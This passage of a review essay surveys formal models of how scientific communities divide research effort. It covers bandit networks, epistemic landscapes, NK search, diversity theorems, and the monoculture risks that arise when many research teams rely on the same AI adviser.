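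Groups with the same average performance can also face very different risks. In groups of 48 with very few links, about 80% of people had found the better method after 2,000 rounds, and the figure varied little between runs. Groups with 78% of all possible links had about the same average, but everyone was right in roughly three-quarters of the runs and everyone was wrong in the rest. This difference probably should concern a community that gets only one try, though it might not matter to one that can recover from a total failure.

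Jonard and colleagues got good results by dividing 96 people into tight clusters and then redirecting about a tenth of the links to random people. Clusters of 12 to 24 generally did best, since each could reach its own conclusion and those that got it wrong could learn from others through the few outside links. Zollman (2025) now calls the relationship between network structure and belief "quite complex".

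### Keeping an option open

Limited communication helps in these models because it preserves transient diversity: the community pursues several approaches long enough for the evidence to show which is better, then agrees on one. The eventual agreement matters too, because a community that still splits its effort between acid and bacteria long after the evidence has settled the question has also failed.

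Stubbornness can also keep a community from settling too early. In later simulations, Zollman gave researchers strong starting beliefs, as if they had already seen many results. When these beliefs were strong enough, the complete network, in which everyone sees everyone else's results, became the most reliable, because no single batch of data could sway everyone. But researchers who were both stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

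A little stubbornness can make the five agents much less likely to abandon the new method. Suppose they all start as though they had already seen it succeed three extra times. The pooled group now drops it in the first round only if all five attempts fail, which has probability 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. The group's chance of ever dropping the method falls from 0.46 to about one in seven. But the agents would also stay longer with a method that really was worse.

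Researchers can also keep testing an option they don't believe in, as Peirce and Laudan would allow. In a model built by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman and rerun by Rosenstock and colleagues, each of eight researchers usually picks the option with the best record but sometimes tries the other one. The cycle, where each researcher sees only two neighbors' results, did better when researchers explored 5% of the time, while the complete network, where everyone sees all results, did better when they explored 35% of the time. If people keep exploring anyway, there is little reason to hide results from them. The differences between the networks also shrank when the better option was easier to identify.

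It is difficult to get anyone to explore, because the person who tests the less promising option makes the sacrifice, while everyone linked to them learns from the result. As Wu and O'Connor explain, Kummerfeld and Zollman concluded that scientists left to themselves will explore less than the community needs, and that funding agencies and prize committees might make up the difference. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024), in *Experimentation in Networks*, find that when people plan ahead, learning from neighbors replaces some of their own experimenting, so a denser network produces less information in total. People are still best off at an intermediate density, where they make enough discoveries and also hear about those of others.

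Wu and O'Connor compare seven routes to transient diversity: fewer links, stubbornness, confirmation bias, funding for exploratory work, distrust between groups, companies that keep their results secret, and prejudice. In the model of prejudice, a dominant group ignores a marginalized group's evidence, so it has less data and spends longer on poor theories. The marginalized group sees everyone's results and more often reaches the truth. Industrial secrecy has a similar effect, which benefits the companies.

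Some of the strongest effects in the models would make poor policies. Nobody should promote prejudice to improve science, and Wu and O'Connor reject several of the other routes as impractical or unethical. They favor having funding bodies coordinate research topics, requiring companies to share their research, and promoting the work of marginalized scholars. Every route that makes a community more likely to agree on the better theory also generally delays agreement.

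*Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares five ways to avoid premature convergence: changing the network's density, the size of the community, the strength of prior beliefs, how people learn, and the number of weak ties between otherwise separate people. Reducing connectivity is only one of these options, and the paper reports that gains in accuracy often use a lot of resources.

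All these models assume that the better option stays better. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* drops that assumption. If everyone takes the action that is best now, they are slow to learn that conditions have changed. Fast communication makes this more likely because everyone finds the current best action quickly. In a changing field, some variety may be worth keeping even after the evidence shows which approach is currently best.

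### When researchers know better but conform

In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis made student doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands. About 10% of the clinic's patients had been dying of childbed fever, and the death rate fell sharply. Other physicians rejected the practice anyway. Weatherall and O'Connor (*Conformity in Scientific Networks*, 2018) use this case to introduce a bandit model in which researchers try to choose the better option but also like to do what their neighbors do. They acknowledge that no one can be sure conformity explains why physicians rejected handwashing.

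In one model, a researcher values an option at its expected success rate plus *k*(*a* − *b*), where *a* is the number of neighbors who chose that option last time and *b* is the number who chose the other. The other option gets the same bonus with the opposite sign, so each extra neighbor on one side shifts the comparison by 2*k*. Suppose the options succeed 55% and 50% of the time and *k* is 0.1. One extra neighbor then counts for 0.2, four times the 0.05 difference in success rates. Even a researcher who knows both rates exactly will therefore choose the worse option if one more neighbor chose it than chose the better one.

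A community of ten researchers in a random network ended up using the better option in 96% of runs when *k* was 0.0005 and in 55% when it was 0.1. Groups did worse when they had more options. At *k* = 0.5, they chose the best of three options 34% of the time and the best of five 19% of the time, both about as often as by random choice. Without conformity, they found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

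Sharing more data doesn't solve the problem of conformity. In the Zollman effect, people stop testing the better option because they have come to doubt it, whereas conformists may all privately believe it is better and still not use it. When Weatherall and O'Connor joined two tightly connected groups by a single link and made conformity strong enough, the groups settled permanently on different options in 25% to 50% of runs. The person at the link could learn which option was better but kept following their own group. Conformity can be useful in other settings, such as when people share only their opinions, because following the majority then combines independent information.

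### Does it matter whether agents hold rival theories?

In the usual bandit models, researchers track how well each option works but don't have competing explanations of why. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) compares these "monist" agents, who hold a single set of estimates, with "pluralist" agents, who hold several theories at once. A pluralist has estimates within each theory and a probability for each theory, and can share either with others.

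The theories are simplified versions of the phlogiston and oxygen accounts of burning. Both predict that a burning substance takes up gas, but the solid loses mass under the phlogiston theory and gains mass under the oxygen theory. In one experiment, sixteen pluralists saw mass fall for 80 rounds and then rise. They were uncertain for a time before moving from phlogiston to oxygen. Monists can only adjust their estimates, so nothing in their beliefs corresponds to a change of theory.

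In another experiment, eight agents observed gas uptake and eight observed changes in mass. When they shared only their estimates within each theory, the agents observing gas uptake favored phlogiston and those observing mass favored oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favor oxygen. A third experiment gave four agents full evidence and twenty agents very weak evidence. The twenty became confident in oxygen within the simulated period only if others shared their support for the theories. Sharing estimates alone modestly improved the twenty agents' predictions, but they adopted the oxygen theory more slowly than agents who shared nothing.

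Hallgren and colleagues tentatively answer no to the question in their title. They show convincingly that what researchers tell each other matters, as well as how many people they tell. But both theories remain available throughout, and agents don't choose their experiments, so they can't lose a theory by ceasing to test it. The results therefore don't show that holding several theories prevents premature convergence. Sharing verdicts also worked well here because the well-informed agents were right, but Palmer's mistaken verdict spread just as effectively.

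### Which assumptions fit copies of one AI?

AI agents form a complete network when they record every result in a shared memory and read it before each decision. If each agent always works on whatever looks best at the moment, it also chooses as Zollman's researchers do. Misleading results do the most damage when both conditions hold.

The researchers in Zollman's model start with different beliefs, which gives them a protection that identical copies lack. If ten researchers draw their starting probabilities at random, the chance that none of them begins by testing the new treatment is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If ten copies share one randomly drawn belief, that chance is one half.

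The five pooling agents, who share a prior and a record, are a closer match. Their 0.46 chance of abandoning the better method also assumes that their attempts are independent. If all five copies make the same attempt in each round, the chance rises to 2/3, the same as for one agent working alone. Five people working in isolation at least have five separate chances to avoid that outcome.

A laboratory can more easily change other assumptions of the models. It can assign one copy to keep testing the new method, even if that copy considers the method worse and whatever the record shows. In the five-agent example, that copy's results would eventually lead the others to return to the new method. The laboratory can also decide what goes into the memory. Hallgren and colleagues suggest that a language model might summarize what each theory predicts without tracking which one the evidence favors,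 and they consider it an open question how well such models can keep track of several theories at once.

The danger of a shared memory also depends on how many experiments the team can run before each decision. Copies that can run thousands of small tests are in the range where Rosenstock and colleagues found little or no benefit from restricting communication. If each test is a long training run and the team can run only five, one unlucky round could end work on the better approach.

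## How should searchers spread out when there are many possible approaches?

Kitcher's chemists choose between two theories, and Zollman's researchers between two treatments. Most fields offer far more options, many of which differ only slightly, such as the same experiment analyzed with a different statistical test. Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) represents the options as a landscape, in which each approach is a point and its scientific value is the height at that point. Scientists don't know the heights in advance, so they learn about them by trying approaches themselves and seeing what others have found.

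### Two hills on a grid

The landscape is a grid of 101 × 101 patches, joined at the edges so that a scientist who walks off one side comes back on the other. Each patch stands for one combination of research question, instruments, method of analysis and background theory. Two smooth hills rise from a plain of zero height. Scientists start at random places on the plain, move one patch at a time, and follow one of three rules:

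- Controls ignore everyone else. They walk straight ahead while the ground rises, and step back and turn in a random direction when it falls. On level ground they occasionally turn at random.
- Followers look at the eight patches around them and move to one that somebody has already visited and that is higher than their own. If there isn't one, they try an unvisited patch.
- Mavericks move to unvisited patches as long as the ground isn't falling, and step back and turn when it does.

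In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, groups of ten mavericks found both peaks 99% of the time, in an average of 80 steps. No group of ten followers found both. Groups of 400 mavericks visited 90% of the patches with a value above zero within 200 steps, while groups of 400 followers stalled at 17%.

Adding ten mavericks raised the share of valuable patches visited from 17% to 28% in a group of 400 followers, and from 7% to 15% in a group of 100. Because the increase was greater in the larger group, Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the mavericks were helping followers get unstuck as well as making their own discoveries. They recommended communities with many followers and a few mavericks.

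But their own results favored a community of only mavericks. The recommendation depends on the assumption that mavericks cost more, which they didn't build into the model. This is plausible, since followers can borrow techniques and equipment from their neighbors, but the simulations don't show how much more mavericks would have to cost for the recommendation to hold.

### Errors in the code

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) reported in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that ten scientists who wandered the plain at random until they reached a hill, and then climbed it, found both peaks in 249 steps on average. Ten controls, who were supposed to search more sensibly, had taken 6,075.

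The program didn't match the published rules. On the plain, controls stood still 98% of the time. Followers moved to visited patches that were only as high as their own, when they should have moved only to higher ones. A lone follower on the plain would therefore step onto a new patch, step back onto the old one, and shuttle between the two forever. Correcting these errors changed the results for groups of ten:

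| Rule | Both peaks found, original | Average steps, original | Both peaks found, corrected | Average steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | none succeeded | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The mavericks did worse than in the original, although Alexander and colleagues report no error in the maverick rule and don't explain the difference. In groups of 200, the corrected controls visited 84% of the valuable patches within 200 steps, compared with 51% for mavericks and 29% for followers.

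The mavericks' apparent effect on followers also disappeared. When Alexander and colleagues counted each subgroup's discoveries separately, they found that 100 followers explored 23% of the valuable patches alone and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The followers had needed help getting unstuck mainly because of the programming error. If anything, the followers hindered the mavericks, since 50 mavericks explored 19% of the valuable patches alongside 100 followers but only 12% alongside 400.

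Alexander and colleagues also point out that people can spread over many approaches even if they all choose by the same rule. They simulated a "swarm" in which every scientist steers away from anyone who comes too close. Groups of 200 took a median of 31 steps to find both peaks, compared with 48 for mavericks. The comparison slightly favors the swarm, because the program occasionally gives a member on a hill the direction of the top. Still, it shows that a community can avoid crowding without a special class of mavericks.

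### When explorers help

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blames implausible modeling choices, rather than the code, for Weisberg and Muldoon's failure to show that mixed communities do best. Followers in their model spend much of their time repeating work, although the model gives no credit for repetition. Real followers can build on earlier work without repeating it, as the economist John Hicks did with John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936). The model's scientists are also extremely short-sighted, because they know only about work on adjacent patches.

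Thoma replaced the rules with two that avoid repetition. Explorers move to the unvisited patch farthest from other people's work, and extractors move to the unvisited patch closest to the best discovery someone else has made. Thoma also varied how far scientists could see and jump.

Groups made up only of explorers did best when searchers could see and jump only one patch. After 50 rounds, a group of 40 explorers had found 15% of the landscape's total value, while a group with equal numbers of explorers and extractors had found 8%. Extractors who can see only one patch away rarely learn that an explorer has found something, so they usually have nothing to build on. Mixed groups did best when the range was three patches or more.

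Mixing the types also made results more predictable at a range of ten patches. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation in the share of value found was 12.5 percentage points for groups of extractors and 3.1 for groups with 40% explorers. When scientists could jump anywhere, mixed groups still did best, but progress was slower because extractors left the lower hill as soon as someone found the higher one.

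At a range of ten, extractors each found more than four times as much value as explorers, so a scientist who wanted only to make important discoveries would never choose to explore. Thoma suggests that prestige and grants for novel work may compensate explorers for this difference.

*Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2016) changed both the landscape and the measure of success. Scientists gradually use up an approach's value by working on it, so it helps to have people in several places. Each scientist can see how well everyone else is doing, but has to walk to a better approach one step at a time. A scientist sets off toward a colleague if the gain in height, divided by the distance, exceeds a personal threshold. A scientist on the plain with a threshold of 100 will head for a colleague on a peak 1,000 units high only from less than ten steps away, while one with a threshold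 of 1 will do so from anywhere on the grid.

On smooth hills, these differences hardly mattered. By round 400, groups of 50 independent scientists (those with high thresholds) had collected 40.5% of the available value, groups of social learners (those with low thresholds) 40.1%, and groups with a wide spread of thresholds 41.1%.

Pöyhönen then scattered 200 small bumps over the landscape to represent dead-end approaches that no small change can improve. Independent scientists got stuck on the bumps and collected 7.4%, while social learners collected 14.6%. Social learners could see a colleague doing better elsewhere, which gave them a reason to walk downhill for a while.

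But social learners tended to herd onto one hill, and once they had used it up, none of them knew where the other was. In a test with 100 bumps, replacing ten of the 50 social learners with independent scientists clearly improved results, especially after round 500. Usually at least one of the ten had stayed on the neglected hill, so the others could follow them there. The best share of independent scientists was between 10% and 20%. Above that, too many people got stuck on bumps.

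Pöyhönen's results make a better case for mixed communities than Weisberg and Muldoon's did, but only for moderately hard problems. Pöyhönen describes such models as thought experiments, since nobody has measured the shape of a real research field, so 10–20% isn't a staffing rule. The results also depend on the model's settings. When scientists used up approaches ten times faster on the landscape with 200 bumps, the independent scientists beat the social learners by 41.1% to 34.0%. Thoma had found that diversity helps on smooth hills, but Pöyhönen found almost no benefit there. One likely reason is that Thoma's scientists can jump to a distant approach as soon as they hear about it.

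The term "maverick" also covers several kinds of behavior. Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks avoid approaches that others have already tried, and Thoma's explorers choose approaches as different from those as they can. Pöyhönen's independent scientists mostly ignore what others are doing, and they are useful because they don't abandon an approach when everyone else does.

*Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity* points out that the models in this family all assume that scientists with the same evidence agree about which approaches are valuable. Real researchers often disagree about this even when they have the same evidence.

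### Choices that depend on each other

Bumps arise when the value of one choice depends on others. For example, a new instrument may be useless without a new method for analyzing its data. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues devised the NK landscape to represent this kind of dependence among genes, and researchers have since used it to study problem solving.

An NK landscape has *N* yes-or-no choices, so there are 2ᴺ possible combinations. Each choice contributes a value between 0 and 1 that depends on its own setting and the settings of *K* other choices. Each choice therefore has a table of 2ᴷ⁺¹ values, one for each way of setting those *K* + 1 choices, and modelers usually fill these tables with random numbers. The height of a combination is the average of its *N* contributions. Two combinations are neighbors if they differ in exactly one choice.

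Suppose a team has to decide whether to adopt a new instrument, a new method of analysis and a new background theory, so *N* is 3. Let *K* be 1, so that each choice's contribution also depends on one other choice. The instrument depends on the analysis, the analysis on the theory, and the theory on the instrument. For simplicity, all three choices use the same invented values. A choice contributes 0.6 if it and the choice it depends on are both old, 0.9 if both are new, and 0.2 if one is old and the other new.

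| New elements adopted | Sum of contributions | Height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Any one | 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.333 |
| Any two | 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.433 |
| All three | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 | 0.900 |

A team that starts with all three elements old and accepts only single changes that raise its score will never make a change, because any single change would lower the score from 0.600 to 0.333. Changing all three together would raise it to 0.900. A team that starts with two new elements reaches 0.900 by adopting the third. Averaged over all eight starting points, a team that tests changes in random order reaches the best combination 75% of the time.

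*K* controls how rugged the landscape is. If *K* is 0, each choice has a best setting regardless of the others, so the landscape has a single peak and small improvements always lead to it. If *K* is *N* − 1, every choice affects every contribution, and with random tables a searcher can't infer anything about a combination's neighbors from its height. Each combination then has a 1 in *N* + 1 chance of being higher than all *N* of its neighbors, so the expected number of peaks is 2ᴺ/(*N* + 1). With 20 choices, that is about 50,000.

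### Does slower communication give better solutions?

Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, put 100 simulated problem solvers on landscapes with *N* = 20 and *K* = 5. In each round, a solver looks at the solutions of the solvers it is linked to. If the best of these is better than its own, it copies that solution whole. Otherwise, it tries changing one choice at random and keeps the change if it helps.

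Groups in which everyone could see everyone else improved faster at first, but groups arranged in a line, where information spread slowly, ended with better solutions. Groups also did better in the long run when members looked at each other's solutions less often.

Two people working on the three-choice problem show why. Ana has kept all the old elements and scores 0.600. Ben has two new elements and scores 0.433. If Ben can see Ana's work, he copies it, and both are stuck at 0.600. If he works alone until he finds his next improvement, he reaches 0.900, and Ana can then copy him. When Ben sees Ana's work, he abandons his approach because it scores lower, even though it is one change away from the best solution. In Zollman's bandit model, researchers drop the better option because chance results mislead them. But Ben's information is accurate, so more data on the two current solutions wouldn't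 help him.

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, tested the idea with people and found the reverse. Groups did better in networks where information had fewer links to cross. In the experiment, groups of 16 played an online game in which they searched a map for oil over 15 rounds, and each player saw the locations and scores of three others. The map had one main peak and many smaller ones, which should have favored slow communication.

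The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Lazer and Friedman's simulated solvers can test only one change at a time, so once they reach a local peak, they can leave it only by copying someone. Mason and Watts's players could try any point on the map, so they could escape on their own. The solvers also copy any better solution they see, whereas the players decided for themselves when to copy and when to explore, and the network influenced those decisions. In the simulation, fast networks are ahead early on, and the experiment's 15 rounds may have been too few for slow ones to catch up. The networks also differed less in the experiment, since every player had three neighbors. The two studies alone can't show which of these differences matters most.

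How closely searchers should stay in contact also depends on what they are looking for. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) asked people in networks of 16 to find facts and then combine them into an answer. Some networks were more clustered, meaning that a person's contacts were more likely to be in contact with one another. Clustering led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. A team might therefore want close contact while it collects evidence and more separation while its members work out what the evidence means, although the experiment didn't test switching between the two.

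People can also copy only part of a solution. In Alexander and colleagues' NK simulations, when one person finds a single change that helps, everyone else adopts it. On random landscapes with 96 choices and *K* = 8, people who shared changes reached an average height of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for a person working alone. With *K* = 16, both reached 0.66. A change that helps one person can hurt another. In the three-choice problem, Ben's score rises from 0.433 to 0.900 when he adopts his last new element, but Ana's would drop from 0.600 to 0.333 if she adopted only that element. Sharing helped much more on landscapes where similar combinations had similar values. On these landscapes, with *K* = 8, it cut the average search from 995 steps to 253 and raised the final height from 0.90 to 0.93.

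Alexander and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether social learning will help a field without knowing the shape of its landscape, which researchers generally don't know. Pöyhönen objects that they treat the landscape as one problem with a best answer, whereas Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape represents many complementary approaches that are all worth some work. A team designing one device needs only transient diversity, but a field such as synthetic biology would do badly if all its members moved to the most productive approach.

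### Do diverse groups beat able ones?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*, proved a theorem that many people cite as a general argument for diversity. In their model, a problem has a finite set of possible solutions, exactly one of which is best. Each solver starts from some solution and either moves to another that is at least as good or gets stuck. Group members take turns, each continuing from where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve on the result.

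Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution, that for every other solution at least one kind of solver can improve on it, and that one kind of solver has the highest average score. They then draw a large pool of solvers at random, with repeats allowed. With probability one, there is a pool size and a group size for which a randomly drawn group does better than the same number of the pool's best individuals.

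A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose there are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Paula reaches 4 from 1 or 2 but gets stuck at 3. Quentin gets stuck at 1 and 2 but can go from 3 to 4. If each starting point is equally likely, Paula averages 3.75 and Quentin 2.75. Two copies of Paula still average 3.75, because they get stuck in the same place. Paula and Quentin together always reach 4.

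In a large enough pool, the best individuals are all copies of the best solver. But a large enough random group contains every kind of solver, and by assumption some member can always improve on anything but the best solution. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that these assumptions practically guarantee the conclusion, and that the theorem can't support the claims people make about real groups. The theorem doesn't show that a random group would beat ten experts who each know something different. It also assumes that everyone recognizes a better solution when they see it, which is often the hard part of research.

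This objection seems right about most uses of the theorem. The evidence from real groups is also mixed. According to *The Diversity Gap*, quantitative studies sometimes find that diversity improves a group's knowledge, but often find no effect and sometimes find harm. The theorem's comparison is less artificial when a laboratory fills a team with copies of its highest-scoring AI model, because the copies may well all get stuck in the same place. Adding a weaker model would help only if it could make progress from there.

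People and AI models may get stuck in different places partly because they find different ideas close together. In *Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (2026), the mathematician Helmut Hofer applies the landscape picture to work with AI and suggests that the distance between two ideas depends on who is searching. He asked a model whether polyfold theory, a kind of geometry he had helped develop for spaces whose dimension can vary, might be useful in AI. The model pointed him to a paper he hadn't known about that had already used the theory to build neural networks. Hofer calls such a connection a "highway" that may be short for the model and long for a mathematician. He presents these distances as questions for a future theory. One successful search doesn't show how often a model's shortcuts are useful.

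## What do the models predict when everyone consults the same AI?

The searchers in these models learn from their own attempts and from each other. Researchers can now also ask an AI system what to try, and many ask the same one. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) call the possible result a monoculture, a science in which one approach to producing knowledge crowds out the rest. They compare it to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient to farm but vulnerable to a single disease.

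Messeri and Crockett argue that researchers may not notice the narrowing. AI tools handle some hypotheses well and others badly, especially those that are hard to express in numbers. Researchers may mistake the hypotheses the tools handle well for the whole set of testable hypotheses, an error Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of exploratory breadth. The stream of new findings from the areas where the tools work makes the mistake harder to see.

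Something similar has happened without AI. When online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than measures of behavior. Questionnaires are easier to run online, so this shift could happen without anyone deciding that behavior mattered less.

Messeri and Crockett don't estimate how much a community would lose this way. Research can also narrow without any illusion. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, Gans models scientists who choose how novel their research should be. For one of the two kinds of AI in the model, scientists ignore a weak system but choose less novel questions to stay within the range of a moderately capable one. Only a very capable system clearly leads them to more novel work.

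### A more accurate tool can make a group worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant still available.

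The same thing can happen to two laboratories choosing among three projects, only one of which will work. Suppose that once one laboratory takes a project, the other has to choose a different one. Each laboratory's own judgment puts the good project first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. A shared AI puts it first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. With these invented numbers, a laboratory's chance of getting the good project is:

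| | Rival uses the AI | Rival uses its own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the AI | 0.400 | 0.475 |
| Uses its own judgment | 0.375 | 0.406 |

Each laboratory does better with the AI whatever its rival does, so both use it. The chance that one of them gets the good project is then 0.800, compared with about 0.813 if both had used their own judgment.

The difference comes from the 40% of cases in which the AI's first choice is wrong. In those cases, a second laboratory gets the good project 50% of the time if it uses the same list and 62.5% of the time if it uses its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate this with a committee that has hired its top candidate and has a second post to fill. Under many assumptions about how rankings go wrong, the committee should rank the remaining candidates again the next day, even though the new ranking will be no more accurate than the old one.

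The best arrangement in the example has one laboratory use the AI and the other use its own judgment, which gives a combined chance of 0.850. Neither would volunteer to go without the AI, but a director in charge of both could assign the roles. As the AI improves, this arrangement remains better than having both laboratories use it until the AI is perfect, provided its errors stay evenly split between second and third place.

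Sharing the AI is worse than neither laboratory using it when the AI puts the good project first less than 62.5% of the time. Above that, the AI's accuracy makes up for the shared errors. Below about 56%, a laboratory whose rival uses the AI would rather use its own judgment, so the two wouldn't both choose the AI. Self-interest therefore leads both laboratories to a worse result only between about 56% and 62.5%.

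Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on ranking errors, such a range always exists for two firms. The losses in their numerical examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case the loss is about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a list makes no difference. In one case with 15 candidates, a firm does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own.

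Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that when firms each choose their source of advice selfishly, they still get at least half the total value of the best arrangement, however many firms and sources there are. The result assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. They find this reassuring. Losing half would be serious for a research program, though the example loses only about 6%.

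The assumption about the order of candidates matters more than the exact limit, because without it the possible loss has no limit. An AI violates this assumption if it consistently ranks one kind of good project below worse ones. Messeri and Crockett have a similar concern, since they expect research to neglect the questions that AI tools handle badly.

The hiring model is also too optimistic when applied to research, because two laboratories can work on the same project, whereas two firms can't hire the same person. If both laboratories in the example pursue the first project on their lists, the chance that at least one is on the good project is 0.60 when they share the AI and 0.75 when they use their own judgment.

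### A simulated community with an AI adviser

In these models, an adviser ranks whole projects. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) consider an AI that can advise on only part of a project. They simulate 100 agents, which can represent research teams, on an NK landscape with 20 yes-or-no choices. Their running example is developing a drug for a neglected disease. The AI can advise on ten of the choices, such as how to screen molecules by computer. It can't advise on the other ten, such as how to involve local people in a clinical trial.

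Each team starts with random choices and has the expertise to change only some of them without help. The number is 5, 10 or 15, and is the same for every team in a community. In each round, a team does one of three things:

- It looks at the teams it has links to and considers copying the whole strategy of the best one. The chance of this is 10% in the main runs.
- If it doesn't do that, it may ask the AI. The chance of this, called the use rate, ranges from 12.5% to 87.5%.
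- Otherwise, it tries changing one random choice within its own expertise.

A team makes a change only if it raises the team's score, but the round is gone either way.

The effect of the AI depends heavily on how separable the two halves of the problem are. In the main runs, the value of each choice depends on ten settings, its own and nine others. Separability is the share of these settings that belong to the same half as the choice. At a separability of 1, all ten do, so the two halves are independent. At 0.6, about four of the ten belong to the other half, so the best way to screen molecules may depend on how the team plans to run its trial.

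Fazelpour and colleagues compare three designs for the AI:

- Uniform advice gives every team the ten AI-advisable settings of whichever team currently has the highest score.
- Randomized advice gives the ten settings of a team drawn at random from the top tenth.
- Fitted advice identifies the one AI-advisable choice whose change would raise the asking team's own score the most.

They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and compared the results with communities that had no AI. They measured diversity as the average number of choices on which pairs of teams disagreed, summed over the run.

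Uniform advice cut diversity by 25% on average. It still helped when separability was 0.8 or more, particularly if teams used it at low to moderate rates. At 0.7 or less, it made little difference at best, and heavy use left communities worse off than they would have been without AI. Diversity fell most on separable problems, but communities often ended up with better strategies there because teams were converging on good ones, so losing diversity wasn't always a bad sign.

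Uniform advice does harm in two ways. Teams that all copy the current leader can settle on a good solution before anyone finds a better one, as in Lazer and Friedman's fast networks. The advice may also not suit the team that asks for it, just as Ben's last change would have lowered Ana's score in the three-choice problem. A team in the simulation would reject such advice, but it would lose a round it could have used to explore, and its neighbors would have one less discovery to learn from.

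The lasting effect of uniform advice also depended on the teams' own abilities. The advice produced substantial gains in the first tenth of the rounds whether teams could change 5 choices or 15. The less capable communities kept a small part of this gain. In the more capable ones, it often turned into a loss, because the teams could have explored most of the problem themselves and had more to lose from agreeing early. A laboratory that judged such a tool after a short trial could therefore adopt it and be harmed later.

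Randomized advice helped only on the separable problems where uniform advice already worked. Its advantage over uniform advice there was that it kept helping even when teams used it heavily. On problems with closely connected halves, it gave teams different suggestions, but they were still unsuitable.

Fitted advice helped over a much wider range, including on the connected problems where the other designs failed. At lower use rates, it left diversity about the same or raised it slightly, because teams in different positions got different suggestions.

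Fitted advice also changes only one setting at a time, while uniform advice changes ten, and this difference might have explained the result. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore tested a fourth design that copies all ten settings from another team, but chooses the team whose settings would work best with the asking team's other choices. This design also did much better than uniform advice, so the fit to the user matters even when the AI changes all ten settings.

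### People should explore what the AI can't

When the two halves were completely separate, fitted advice helped less and did slightly worse than randomized advice. One reason is that fitted advice always takes the best single next step, which can lead to a dead end. A version that could change two choices at once did better.

The other reason is a poor division of labor. Progress on the AI's half helps a team learn about the other half only when the two are connected. When they are separate, the other half stays just as hard. Every round a team spends asking the AI, or exploring the AI's half on its own, then leaves one fewer for the half where only people can make progress.

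Fazelpour and colleagues tested this by changing where the teams' expertise lay. Each team could still change ten choices, but seven were in one half and three in the other. Communities gained considerably more from fitted advice when the seven were in the half that the AI couldn't advise on. The difference appeared at every level of separability and was greatest when the halves were completely separate.

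Kitcher's rule of equal marginal returns suggests the same thing. Once an AI has found the easier improvements in its half, another hour of human work adds more in the other half. The benefit depends on how a community organizes its work, so a laboratory that buys a better AI and leaves everyone's work unchanged may miss much of it.

How much this matters in practice depends on where the boundary lies. The simulation fixes it at ten of 20 choices, but Fazelpour and colleagues note that it moves as AI improves. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, people kept only a few early choices. This left them little to specialize in, though those choices affected everything else.

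### What if the advice is wrong?

In the simulation, the AI that gives fitted advice has access to the true score of every change it considers and to all 20 of the team's current choices. Real systems have to estimate both. Much of what a research team does is also tacit, so people would have to write it down before an AI could take it into account. Fitted advice would therefore probably help less in practice.

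Fazelpour and colleagues also tried an AI that sometimes suggests a random change instead of the best one. This AI did slightly worse, but the overall pattern stayed the same. This is a fairly gentle test, because random mistakes differ from team to team. An AI that consistently overrates one kind of method would push every team in the same direction.

The simulated teams can also see at once whether a change would raise their score, so a bad suggestion wastes only one round. Real researchers may spend a year on a bad suggestion before discovering the problem, and they are most likely to ask for advice where they can't judge the answer themselves. Uniform advice did harm even with this immediate feedback, so the simulation probably understates the danger.

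In a simulation from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), each study measures the size of an effect with some error that researchers don't detect. Part of the error is unique to the study and averages out as more studies appear. The rest comes from a shared bias and from errors that studies have in common because they use the same tools and data. This part never averages out, and it grows as more researchers use AI.

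For example, suppose each study's error has a variance of 1. The average of ten independent, unbiased studies has an expected squared error of 1/10, or 0.10. Suppose AI makes it possible to run 100 studies, but gives them all a bias of 0.3 and makes 20% of the variance common to all of them. The expected squared error is then 0.3² + 0.2 + 0.8/100, or about 0.30. Running more of these studies could not reduce it below 0.29.

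In the simulation, the community knows most at an intermediate level of AI use. The best level is lower in mature fields, where extra studies add little. Intermediate use also does best with every design in the simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues, although the simulated teams make no errors of this kind. Both models leave out competition for credit, which might lead individuals to use AI more than is good for the group.

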